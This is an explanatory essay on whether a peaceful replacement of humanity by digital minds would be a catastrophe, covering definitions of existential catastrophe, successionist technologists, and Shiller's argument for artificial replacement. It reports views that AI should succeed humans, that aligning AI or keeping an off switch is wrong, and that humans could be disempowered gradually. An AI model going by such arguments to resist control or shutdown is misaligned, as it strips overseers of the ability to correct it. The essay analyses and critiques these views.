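# Whether peaceful replacement of humans by digital minds counts as catastrophe

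## What a peaceful replacement would be

A peaceful replacement of humanity is a possible future in which minds that run on computers take the place of humans, who cease to exist or stop influencing the course of events without anyone killing them. Warnings about AI and human extinction usually describe mass death, which almost everyone agrees would be terrible. People disagree about whether replacement without killing would be terrible too.

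Suppose that people gradually stop having children by choice, and everyone already alive lives to a good age. By the time the last human dies, a large civilisation of digital minds runs the Earth and has begun to settle other planets. Some philosophers and technologists think this would be terrible, others see nothing to regret, and a few would call it progress.

### Basic terms

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers, whether engineers build it from scratch or copy it from a brain. Researchers define the term differently. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 specialists, counted only computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience. That could include a brain simulation, but not a machine without the capacity, however intelligent. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses observable traits instead, because it is easier to tell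 which systems appear to matter morally than which do. This looser definition works better for the question of replacement, because people disagree about whether the successors would feel anything, and a definition that required experience would settle that in advance.

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. On most views, a dog is a moral patient and a dishwasher is not. Moral patients differ from moral agents, which can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent, and a digital mind could in principle be either, both or neither. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, today's AI systems could already be moral patients, but for that to be true, either most of the standard accounts of morality or the mind would have to be mistaken, or the systems would have to satisfy those accounts in some way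 that is not obvious.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what humans want or value. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who sees the problem of control as getting highly capable systems to act reliably on human intentions and interests. Alignment does not guarantee that humans survive. If people came to want digital heirs instead of children, a perfectly aligned AI would help them bring that about.

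### Four test cases

Arguments about replacement often slide from one scenario to another, so it helps to fix the facts of a few.

In the **dying-out case**, humans choose to stop having children, while new digital minds keep coming into existence. Everyone already alive dies of old age, illness or accident, as people do today. Humans run their own affairs until the last of them dies, and digital minds make every decision after that.

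**The minority case.** Humans survive as a small, unimportant group in a civilisation of digital minds. Enough are born to keep the group in existence, but new digital minds vastly outnumber new humans. People run their households and perhaps their towns, while digital minds decide anything larger, including what happens to the rest of the Earth and to space. This shift could happen fast. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, and the median estimates suggested that within five years digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans.

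In the **merger case**, humans upload themselves (copy their minds onto computers) or alter themselves step by step until no biological humans remain. Everyone who changes does so willingly. Biological bodies die and biological births stop, but people dispute whether any *person* has died. Decisions stay with the transformed humans and any new minds they create.

In the **handover case**, the human population continues, with births and deaths as before, but AI makes the decisions that shape the future. Scott Alexander (2026) sketches several versions in *Against Against Handover*. In a mild one, AI soldiers are loyal to democracy rather than to any official, so that no president can use them for a coup. In a stronger one, voters elect an AI as president.

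In the dying-out and minority cases, successors displace humans. In the merger case, humans turn into the successors, and in the handover case, AI governs people who are still there. The minority and handover cases are easy to confuse because humans live on with less say in both. Chin and colleagues distinguish them by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which people can have at one level and lack at another. The human minority controls small matters but not large ones, and it may not get what it wants from the wider civilisation at all. Under a handover to aligned AI, people might get most of what they want, even on the largest questions, without setting those goals or being able to change them. On this definition, that is still a loss of control, though a far more comfortable one.

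Such a loss, if it lasts, is usually called disempowerment, meaning that humans no longer influence events, whether or not anyone dies. Chin and colleagues summarise three mechanisms described by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI systems may dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to acquire desirable things, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in determining humanity's future. A handover necessarily involves only disenfranchisement, though the other two might accompany it.

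### Extinction as an event and as a state

"Extinction" can mean an event, the deaths, pain, fear and lost years of life that people suffer as the species ends, or it can mean the resulting state, a world with no humans in it. The difference resembles the one between dying and being dead. A person may dread a painful death but feel calm about no longer existing, or the reverse.

A violent extinction involves both an event, in which people's lives are cut short, and a lasting state, in which there are no humans. If humans died out peacefully, most of the event's harm would be absent, because nobody would lose years of life they would otherwise have had. The last generations might still be lonely and find that work done for posterity had lost its point, although the digital minds would be heirs of a kind and could look after them. The resulting state would be the same as after a massacre, with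 humans permanently gone.

This explains why people who agree completely about violent extinction can disagree about peaceful extinction. People who object only to suffering and early death have little left to object to if the replacement is peaceful, but for people who think a world without humans lacks something of great importance, nearly all of the objection still applies.

Replacement also differs from the extinctions that philosophers usually discuss, which leave the world empty or to other animals. After a replacement, digital minds would remain, and they might do science, make art and be happy. If they really did, they could make up for the loss of those goods, but not for the loss of humans. So it matters whether someone who mourns the end of humanity mourns humans in particular or the things that only humans have brought about so far.

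A merger would leave no biological humans, though everyone who used to be biological might still exist. The minority and handover cases involve no extinction in either sense, and the only thing humans might lose is influence.

### Why "existential catastrophe" does not settle the matter

Academic work on the gravest risks relies on the concept of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential by extinction or other means. This definition does not settle whether peaceful replacement counts as a catastrophe. Going through the standard wordings piece by piece shows why.

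The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition of existential catastrophe in 2013. As Greaves (2023) reconstructs it in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, an existential catastrophe is either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, short of extinction, a drastic and permanent loss of that life's "potential for desirable future development".

Greaves explains that the extinction clause is limited to "premature extinction" because physics will eventually end humanity whatever anyone does, so only an early end can be a catastrophe that matters for decisions. In the dying-out case the human line does end early, but the clause concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life". An intelligent machine civilisation that began on Earth seems to qualify, if one is willing to call it life. Bostrom chose the broad phrase on purpose. In a passage quoted in Convergence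 Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity*, he writes that if humans evolved or modified themselves out of their species, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe". That remark fits the merger case well, but it does not obviously cover minds that a company has built from scratch while humans die out.

Greaves does extend the point to such minds, writing that replacement by AI "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", provided that the successors have what made humans special, which she takes to be intelligence and sentience, the capacity to feel. The impartial point of view gives no extra weight to humans for being human, unlike a partial view, which has special concern for them. Bostrom's wording does not mention sentience, so replacement by an intelligent civilisation that felt nothing would not meet his extinction clause. It would meet Greaves's amended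 clause, which refers to "intelligent, sentient life". Even then, she adds, there need be no existential catastrophe if the unfeeling AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

The remaining branch of Bostrom's definition depends on the meaning of "potential" and "desirable". After considering several measures of potential, Greaves settles on expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. Roughly, an event is an existential catastrophe if it reduces expected value by a large fraction of the amount that humanity's immediate, painless extinction would. She rejects using the value of the best future still possible, because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. If a global dictatorship had a 1% chance of being overthrown, for example, the best future would still be possible, but the takeover would plainly be a catastrophe.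 She also rejects assuming that humanity will follow the best possible course, since many catastrophes consist in its failure to do so.

In the dying-out case, suppose for illustration that painless extinction with no successors would lose 100 units of expected value. If a flourishing digital civilisation worth 95 follows, the loss is 5 and there has been no existential catastrophe. If the successors feel nothing and produce nothing of worth, the loss is the full 100, even though what happens to humans is the same in both cases. Anyone who thinks that most of the 100 depended on there being *humans* will reject the figure of 95, so the disagreement about replacement remains, as a disagreement about what counts as "desirable".

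A further difficulty, which Greaves acknowledges, is that using extinction as the benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself very bad. Someone who sees no harm in a voluntary, painless extinction will need a different benchmark.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe more briefly in his book *The Precipice* (2020), as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he explains that "humanity" should include any "new kinds of moral agents" that humans give rise to. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons. A digital population that was intelligent and happy but indifferent to right and wrong would therefore satisfy Greaves's condition but fall outside Ord's extended "humanity".

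Convergence Analysis suggests reading "potential" in Ord's formula as the potential that humanity "(or its 'descendants')" has to cause morally valuable outcomes. It is unclear which digital minds would count as descendants. Most people would say that an uploaded copy of someone's mind is a descendant, as a child is, if it has any relation to us at all. Whether an AI system trained in a data centre is one depends on what one thinks we pass on to our descendants.

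Under these definitions, whether a handover to AI counts as a catastrophe also depends on how it turns out. If AI governed badly and nobody could remove it, the case would be much like the dictatorship Greaves describes. If AI governed well, the handover's permanence alone would not make it a catastrophe on the expected-value reading, although someone who values self-government for its own sake could consider its loss large.

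### Verdicts and predictions

Someone could see the peaceful replacement of humans by digital minds as a disaster, as neutral, or as progress, and their view may depend on how it happens. For example, they could welcome humans merging with digital minds but deplore humans dying out.

Successionism is the view that AI should succeed humans as the leading form of life, even if humans die out. Handoverism, a term in use since autumn 2026, is the view that humans should live on but that it may be wise to let aligned AI govern.

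Judging replacement good or bad, or choosing a label for it, doesn't establish whether it is likely, whether people could avoid it, or whether it would really be peaceful. Debates constantly mix these questions with the judgments and labels. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideologies spread, predicts belief systems that present replacement as some mixture of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". The first two words express approval, but a person can think an outcome is inevitable and also dreadful.

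*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He is worried about AI that humans cannot control, so the figure covers neither the likelihood of a peaceful replacement nor whether one would be bad. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at a median of 90%, and the chance that someone creates them by 2100 at 65%. The organisers warn that the survey probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously. Even if digital minds are created, they could exist for centuries without replacing anybody.

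Even people who dislike the prospect disagree about whether and how it could be avoided. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the only plan he knows of that avoids handing over control, and is not at least as doomed as handing it over, is not to build superintelligent AI. He disagrees there with the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants humans to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI.

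Peacefulness is the easiest of the three to take for granted, because the test cases stipulate it. A real transition might involve no killing and still not be one that people chose. Chin and colleagues cite work by Kulveit and others on gradual disempowerment, in which economies, cultures and states drift away from human preferences because the incentives that shape them change. In that account, humans end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes even though nobody attacks anyone.

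## Technologists who call AI successors progress

Since the 1980s, a small number of roboticists, computer scientists and company founders have argued that digital minds should take over from humans, or that it would be no tragedy if they did. Some made this case in their own books and talks. For others, the only evidence is someone's memory of a party or a reporter's selected quotes, which are less reliable.

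### From *Mind Children* to a birthday party

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that he expected machines to outgrow human intelligence. He regarded them as humanity's offspring, who would inherit our culture instead of our genes. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* in a 1994 *Scientific American* essay, and answered that they would, and that they would be our children. Both men also expected people to rebuild their own brains or move their minds into machines, so the futures they described resemble humans merging with machines as much as humans dying out.

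Younger futurists had similar ideas. *The Silicon Man*, a 2026 Arena Magazine essay by senior editor Ginevra Davis, describes the extropians, a Bay Area movement of the 1980s and 1990s devoted to fighting entropy and death. They looked forward to the Singularity, the point at which self-improving AI surpasses human understanding, and thought people had a duty to bring it about quickly because there was so much disease and hunger. In 1996 the 17-year-old Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that building superintelligence was the "Interim Meaning of Life". He changed his mind some years later and became one of the best-known people warning that superintelligent AI would destroy everything humans care about.

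Larry Page's views are known only at second hand. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) repeats Musk's claim that Page, the co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" in 2015 for siding with humans against digital minds. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled the argument in his book *Life 3.0*, placing it at Musk's birthday party. Frank Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* takes Tegmark's account from a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price. In Tegmark's account, Page argues that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". The two accounts agree on the substance, but Musk later founded companies that compete with Google.

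### Advocates since 2022

The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Based Beff Jezos, founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement in 2022. Vox quotes him describing it as a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He has also written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that he does not mind whether intelligence runs on living cells or on chips, which is a weaker position than wanting humans gone. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put the label in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman, who has written about humans merging with machines, told Verdon on X that "you cannot outaccelerate me". None of this amounts to endorsing replacement,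 since many people like e/acc simply because they want faster technology.

Richard Sutton has been more explicit. He helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and he shared the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's top prize. In a 2023 talk on AI succession, he argued that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. Two years later, Landymore reports, Sutton told Price for the *Journal* essay that there was nothing "sacred" about humans, that most species go extinct, and that we are the most interesting part of the universe only for now. He thought replacing humans "would be OK" if they really were holding the universe back from being as good as it could be, which leaves open whether they are.

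Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has organised events about the AI he hopes for, a "worthy successor" so far beyond us that we would want it to replace humanity. Vox attended his invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, on condition that it named only the keynote speakers. One of them, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

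The guests also disagreed about whether to improve the human species or leave it behind. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then take charge of its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make the transition. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* describes a similar pattern in traditional stories about the end of the world, in which a time of trials usually leaves only the worthy. The biologist's future is peaceful only if the people who are not selected can go on living as they were.

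Davis's essay, published in March 2026, is the most sustained recent defence. She concludes that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life even if nothing recognisably human were left in 10,000 years. She does not promise that the change would be gentle. Near the end she concedes that life's meaning may be beyond our understanding, much as the ants killed in building New York could never understand "the project that they died for". Her argument does not depend on nobody being killed, so someone can agree that humans may give way without insisting that it happen peacefully.

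### Musk's bootloader posts

Musk's own position is harder to determine. In August 2014 he posted that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", adding that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the main system and then stops. In April 2025 Musk repeated the comparison without expressing hope or regret. Davis thinks he sounds resigned in the later post, though she also finds some awe in it.

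By October 2026 Musk seemed to have turned the warning into something like an ambition. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he now thought humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, although he still stressed the risks of AI. He runs a rocket company and is keen on putting data centres in space, so he also has a commercial interest in this future.

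The post could mean that humans will have done their job and may leave. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had already reached a similar conclusion in February, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, writing that Musk did not seem very concerned about whether humans survive and would be satisfied as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. But Mowshowitz also calls Musk an unreliable narrator who often says things that are plainly false, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one remark.

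The post could also mean that humans will send intelligence to the stars and still be around afterwards. Musk's later remarks fit this reading better. That October, he told his biographer Walter Isaacson that he could not imagine humans staying in control once there was a million times more digital than biological intelligence. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he added that he hoped AI would be nice to us, which assumes that people would still exist. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports that on 1 December he told a podcast he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI develop. These remarks put him closer to the minority case than to the dying-out case, but they do not show what he would accept if only humanity or AI could flourish.

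### The argument from cosmic evolution

In the posts and interviews, technologists state conclusions more often than reasons. Their most ambitious reason is that intelligence has been developing for billions of years and humans are one stage of it. Davis argues that minds had to begin in carbon but will do better in silicon. Carbon forms an enormous variety of compounds in water, and some of these could have combined into molecules that copied themselves, which allowed evolution to start without a designer. Silicon does not organise itself in this way, but once people have purified it, it makes excellent switches for digital computers. People can copy a digital program exactly, edit it, or move it to a new machine when the old one breaks, none of which they can do with a brain. Davis adds that if digital intelligence had come first, it would have had no reason to make humans, whereas humans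 are racing to make it.

This history supports welcoming successors only if one also claims that humans matter for their intelligence or consciousness and not for the kind of body that supports it. The argument is then quite strong. Most people think it was good that apes gave rise to humans, even though the other apes lost most of the planet as a result. It is awkward to call the process good for as long as it led to us and bad once we would be the ones to lose.

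The argument moves too quickly from what will happen to what ought to happen. Page reportedly called digital life "natural and desirable", but evidence that it is natural does not show that it is desirable. Cancer is natural, and so were the deaths of a large share of children before modern medicine. Being inevitable would not make an outcome good either, and this one depends partly on engineers who could decide to do something else.

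Davis tries to bridge the gap by appealing to purpose. She suggests that humans might be for building superintelligence in the same sense that a finch's beak is for cracking nuts, although nobody designed it. But the beak has that function because earlier finches with similar beaks cracked nuts and left more offspring. No earlier humans left more offspring by building superintelligence, so natural selection cannot have shaped us for it. Her thought experiment about which kind of mind came first shows only that one had to precede the other, just as plants had to exist before coal could form but were not for making coal.

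Davis herself raises a further difficulty, borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick. If we learned that aliens had bred us for food, we would know our purpose, but hardly anyone would embrace being eaten as the meaning of life. Davis accepts that a purpose must also be good, and she calls the goodness of superintelligence the most tenuous part of her case. Landymore objects that people who treat humans as an expendable stepping stone still give them an inherently important part in the story of the cosmos, and that it is unclear why the cosmos should require anything of us.

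A defender can answer that the cosmic language is optional. Sutton claims only that if humans were standing in the way of something much better, it would be all right for them to give way, and that does not require the universe to have a plan. But the argument then depends entirely on a judgment about which future is better, not on the history of carbon and silicon. That history does make it hard to assume that humans are the best minds there could ever be. Davis is surely right that something kinder and cleverer is possible, but parents do not treat the existence of kinder and cleverer children as a reason to exchange their own.

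### The argument from parenthood

Sutton would say that the new minds *are* our own. In the remarks that Landymore reports, he asks whether a parent would want a button that turned a child off if it did the wrong thing, and complains that people discussing AI simply assume we want that sort of control. He is appealing to the familiar fact that every generation leaves the world to people it cannot control, and that most parents hope their children will surpass them. Nobody thinks it a catastrophe that almost everyone born in 1900 is dead and that others have taken over. If AI systems are also our children, it seems mean to call it theft when they inherit the world.

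AI models also resemble humanity more closely than earlier theorists expected. Davis notes that today's models learn from trillions of fragments of human text, from ancient books to careless posts, so almost everyone who has written anything online has left a small trace in them. At Faggella's symposium, a researcher from a major AI company went further, telling Vox's reporter that it would be all right if no humans survived, because the machines had learned from human writing and in that sense the human spirit would live on.

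Parts of the comparison with parenthood are sound. If a digital mind could suffer, its makers would owe it something, as parents owe their children, and it might be cruel to create one on the understanding that they could switch it off at will. Children also come to hold beliefs their parents find strange, and parents have to accept this. Davis points out that much of what we now call moral progress would have looked alien to people in the past.

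But a human baby is born with a human nervous system, and parents know from long experience roughly what sort of adult to expect. Nobody has that experience with superintelligent machines. Learning from human text is weaker evidence of kinship than it may appear, because a system could learn to predict everything people write about love without loving anyone.

Parents also control their children a good deal. They lock the medicine cabinet, and the law takes over some of that control once the child grows up. Sutton's button is disturbing because pressing it would kill the child. Testing an AI system before release, supervising it and limiting what it can reach are more like locking the cabinet. But many safety researchers also want an off switch, and if AI systems turn out to be moral patients, those researchers will have to justify it in a way that parents have never had to.

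Comparing digital minds to children also raises the question of what human descendants are owed. In the dying-out case, digital minds inherit in place of human grandchildren who were never born. In the minority case, they take most of the future while human descendants are alive and may want a share of it. A parent who left everything to one child would owe the others an explanation. Parents also decide only for their own families, whereas a handful of companies would be producing heirs for eight billion people, most of whom had no say.

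According to Vox, successionists think it wrong to keep AI systems down, or even to align them with human values, because these systems could become our moral superiors. If they did, this would be a serious objection to controlling them, just as it would be wrong to run the life of an adult child who was wiser than oneself. But it would only be a reason to let digital minds live their own lives, not a reason for humans to hand over what they have and die out.

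### The argument from worthiness

Faggella's argument avoids some of these problems because he does not welcome every possible successor. At the New York symposium he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch. The flame is the capacity for experience and moral value, which may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. The torch matters because it carries the flame, and humans may not be the best torch. Landymore quotes a blunter version, in which Faggella denies that "opposable thumbs" will be the home of all moral value until the heat death of the universe.

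What would make a successor worthy? In his own writing, Faggella puts most weight on two properties, consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis. The second is a term from biology for a living system's ability to produce and maintain itself, which he extends to the ability to keep developing new powers and forms of value. The symposium talk, as Vox describes it, adds two things that a successor might do. Taken one at a time, the criteria are of very different kinds:

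- **Consciousness.** There has to be something it is like to be the successor. This excludes a brilliant machine that feels nothing, but nobody has an agreed test for telling the two apart.
- **Autopoiesis.** The successor has to keep itself going and keep growing. This is a measure of ability more than of merit, since a cancer also maintains itself and grows.
- **Reach.** It should be able to spread the flame much further than humans can. That is good only if the lives it spreads are good, because a civilisation that suffered would spread its suffering just as far.
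- **New value.** It should generate bliss and forms of moral value that humans could never dream of. This would count for most if it were true, and it is also the hardest to check, because we could not recognise such value in advance.

These conditions separate Faggella from Verdon, who wants advanced AI as fast as possible. If a successor can fail to meet them, there is reason to wait until someone can tell whether it does. Faggella would consider an AI that turned the universe into paperclips, Yudkowsky's well-known example, as much of a disaster as anyone else would.

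One commenter on *Alignment and Succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is open to succession but judges a successor's worthiness by whether its character is admirable, rather than on a cosmic scale. The commenter agrees that it would be foolish to maximise a single quantity such as entropy or intelligence. As a deliberately silly alternative, they suggest replacing every human with a copy of the AI model Claude 3 Opus, and they call anyone who would prefer this crazy, because such a world could not even sustain itself. But they can imagine people finding a later model so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that the idea no longer seems mad. People can judge an AI system's character at least partly by living alongside it.

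It is still unclear who should decide whether an AI successor counts as progress. Humans would use human standards, which successionists think are too parochial to settle the future of the universe. A successor would be judging itself. Appealing to a standard set by the universe does not help either, because we have no way to observe one. And if the decision falls to whoever happens to be building the system, everyone else has to live with those builders' preferences.

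Davis is willing to trust the successor. She argues that there is no reason to assume silicon minds would have worse moral judgment than carbon ones, and that if goodness is a real feature of the universe, a greater intelligence should be better at finding it. If goodness is not real, she argues, then nothing mattered anyway and we have lost nothing by trying. The young Yudkowsky had made a similar bet. He thought a superintelligence would have a better chance than humans of "discovering the true moral right", of having the power to act on it, and of wanting to. The bet could fail on the third point. Intelligence may well help with the first two, but it need not make a mind want to do right, since a clever torturer can understand that pain is bad for his victim and still inflict it.

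Davis's alternatives also leave out the possibility that things matter because creatures care about them, even if goodness does not exist independently of those creatures. Human friendships and projects would then have value, and a superintelligence could fully understand this without caring about any of them. Her bet would then have a downside, because we could lose all of them.

The best reply is that we cannot avoid judging. A decision to keep humans in charge forever would also settle the future of the universe by human taste, and humans have never had to prove that they deserve to rule. Parents, voters and reformers all act on fallible ideas of what is better. This reply seems right, but it does not make the options equal. Delaying succession lets people change their minds later, which they cannot do once they have died out, so a judge who might be mistaken has reason to prefer delay.

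### How much influence these people have

Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, along with staff of think tanks that directly shape the US government's AI policy. It concludes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. The attendance is good evidence that people close to the most advanced AI systems are interested enough in the subject to spend an evening on it. It is weaker evidence of what they believe, since Carson attended to disagree, and it is not evidence of their employers' policies.

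Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, gave the *Journal* a more measured estimate, which Landymore quotes. Lanier said that some in the field regard attachment to humans as a "reprehensible mind virus" and think people should get out of the way of AI. He called their number "small", but said that they hold "stations of great influence". Lanier knows this world well, though he was giving only an impression. Sutton, the most distinguished of the advocates, does not run a large technology company or design its models.

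Successionists are hard to count. They know their view is taboo, which is why Vox could name so few of them, and others may keep quiet altogether. But the writer Jasmine Sun told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a 2026 interview that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label and that people gain status by building something disruptive. Some of the boldest talk about replacing humans may therefore be showing off.

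Sun also explained that a small number of people with this view could still matter, because so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs can strongly influence decisions that may affect a whole civilisation. She finds it hard to see how safety policy can advance when prominent people disagree about whether humans should stay in control. The clearest sign of influence would be a company dropping a safeguard, or training a system differently, because its leaders wanted AI to succeed humans. A guest list cannot show whether that has happened.

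## The argument that better artificial lives should replace ours

Sutton thought it would be all right for humans to give way to something much better, but he did not argue that we ought to. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a paper that the journal *Bioethics* published in 2017, does. Derek Shiller is a philosopher, and he ignores cosmic evolution and asks only how well the inhabitants of the future will live. In outline, he argues as follows:

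1. If we can greatly improve the well-being of later generations at a comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
2. We will be able to make artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than human lives.
3. Resources are limited, and the land, energy and materials that sustain humans would do more good sustaining these creatures.
4. Humans could die out in relative comfort, so the cost to us would be low.
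5. Therefore, once we can make such creatures, we should engineer our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

When Shiller says "engineer", he has in mind something like the dying-out case, perhaps with each generation much smaller than the last. He rules out forcing extinction on anyone and does not want anyone to commit suicide. He expects the final humans to have their artificial progeny for company. He allows that people may have a right to go on having children, and that we might do nothing wrong by continuing to exist as a species. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

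In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the animals' resources for artificial creatures, since wild animals live desperate and uncertain lives.

In his premise about better lives, he assumes that artificial minds could resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, which he admits is controversial. He also assumes that it would be comparatively easy to leave out our faults. Evolution shaped us to survive, not to be happy, so we age, want things we cannot have and treat each other cruelly, but a designer starting afresh would not have to copy these traits.

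### What we owe to later generations

Shiller's defense of his first premise starts from the widely held belief that it would be wrong to make later generations much worse off for a small benefit to ourselves. His example is global warming. Different climate policies lead different people to meet and have children, so many of the people who suffer under a bad policy would never have existed under a good one. Most of us still think the bad policy is wrong. Shiller infers that we have reason to prefer a future whose inhabitants live well to one whose inhabitants live badly, even when they are different people. He sees no good ground for thinking that this reason counts against making the future worse but not in favor of making it better.

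One might answer that we must not change history's present course for the worse, but need not change it for the better. Shiller replies that history has no clear present course when the future depends so heavily on our choices. That may be true of many policies, but it is less convincing here, because people have always had children and continuing to do so is about as clear a default as there is.

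He also points out that almost any large policy will have some bad effects in the far future. If harms counted and benefits did not, we could hardly do anything. This is a good reason to let benefits offset harms, but it does not show that we are obliged to produce benefits. The pleasure a new railway gives its passengers may justify the noise of building it without obliging anyone to build railways.

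Shiller's argument for replacement fails if this first premise alone is false, although people could still choose to die out for other reasons. Anyone who rejects the premise needs another explanation of why ruining the climate is wrong. Shiller describes the view that we owe later generations little as extreme and says few people hold it. A more moderate critic can accept that we owe later generations a decent world but deny that we owe anyone the best possible one, or that beings who might never exist have any claim on us to create them.

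Shiller also draws on procreative beneficence, a principle that the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001. It holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they can expect to have the best life. Savulescu had medical choices in mind. For example, a couple choosing between two embryos during fertility treatment should reject the one that carries a gene for a painful disease. Shiller argues that if artificial progeny would have better lives than a child from either embryo, the same principle favours making them instead. He considers it morally irrelevant that they would be made of silicon. He does not rely on the principle alone, because it covers only the next generation, while the benefits of a lasting utopia would keep accumulating.

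The principle does not extend easily to artificial progeny. Savulescu and Guy Kahane's 2008 version, which *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* cites, concerns couples who have already decided to have a child. A couple who want a baby might reasonably say that a robot is not one of the children they could have. Humanity continues when one couple selects an embryo, but if every couple chose artificial progeny, it would end without any of them having decided that it should. Comparing one child's prospects with another's would not show whether a world without humans would lack something important.

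### Putting numbers on it

Invented numbers make it easier to see how much each premise contributes to the conclusion. Suppose the Earth can support 10 billion lives at a time. A human life has a welfare of 60 points and an artificial life 90, where zero means a life with nothing good or bad in it. A human generation then has a total welfare of 600 billion points, and an artificial generation 900 billion. Suppose also that mild sadness about dying out lowers the welfare of each member of the last human generation by 5 points, a total loss of 50 billion. The first artificial generation has 300 billion points more welfare than the humans who would have lived in its place. That gain is six times the loss, and every later generation adds another 300 billion.

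Shiller also expects artificial creatures to use resources more efficiently. If each needed half as much as a human, the Earth could support 20 billion of them, with a total of 1,800 billion points. But 20 billion successors at 40 points each would also have a higher total than humanity, 800 billion compared with 600 billion, even though each would have a worse life than a human. Someone who only adds up welfare would have to prefer these successors, but Shiller avoids this result by requiring that successors' lives be significantly better than ours.

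**A larger loss.** Suppose that dying out is miserable and each of the last humans loses 40 points, leaving them with 20. The total loss is now 400 billion, but the successors still make up for it before the end of their second generation. Even if the last humans lost all 60 points, the total would break even after two generations. Shiller's principle, however, applies only when we lose comparatively little. The loss here is too large, so he has no argument for replacement in this case, even though the total favours it.

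He does not say exactly what we should compare the loss with. A loss of 40 points is large beside the 30-point difference between a human life and an artificial one, but any finite loss is tiny beside an endless series of happier generations. His remark about relative comfort suggests that he wants to protect the last humans, which only the first comparison would do. If dying out would be miserable but the rest of his argument is sound, people have reason to look for a gentler way to die out, or to wait until there is one, but not necessarily to abandon the idea.

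Suppose instead that humans live off farmland while digital minds run on solar power in space, and neither needs what the other uses. Together they have 1,500 billion points, so ending humanity would lose 600 billion of them. If the premise about limited resources is false but the others hold, Shiller's argument gives us a reason to create successors but no reason to die out. The philosopher Émile Torres highlights this part of the reasoning in *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, published in Truthdig. Torres cites Shiller as an example of people who want to avoid an extinction that leaves no successors but would welcome the end of our species once successors exist, because we would otherwise use up resources that they could turn into value more efficiently.

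Shiller could reply that farmland can hold solar panels. As long as anything humans use could support better lives, keeping humans lowers the total. If the two groups split a fixed supply evenly, the total is 750 billion, well short of the maximum of 900 billion. But a small human population reduces it very little. With 100 million humans and 9.9 billion successors, the total is 897 billion, a third of one per cent below the maximum. Anyone who thinks human survival has even slight value of its own should accept that loss.

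Shiller more or less agrees, writing that keeping a token number of humans in small communities would be consistent with the spirit of his proposal. This is a larger concession than his talk of engineering extinction suggests, because it makes humans dying out the minority case.

If there is a 20 per cent chance that the successors feel nothing, and a life without feeling is worth zero, the expected welfare of an artificial life falls from 90 to 72, and that of a generation falls to 720 billion. This is still more than the 600 billion for a human generation. With these numbers, humans would come out ahead only if the chance of unfeeling successors exceeded one in three.

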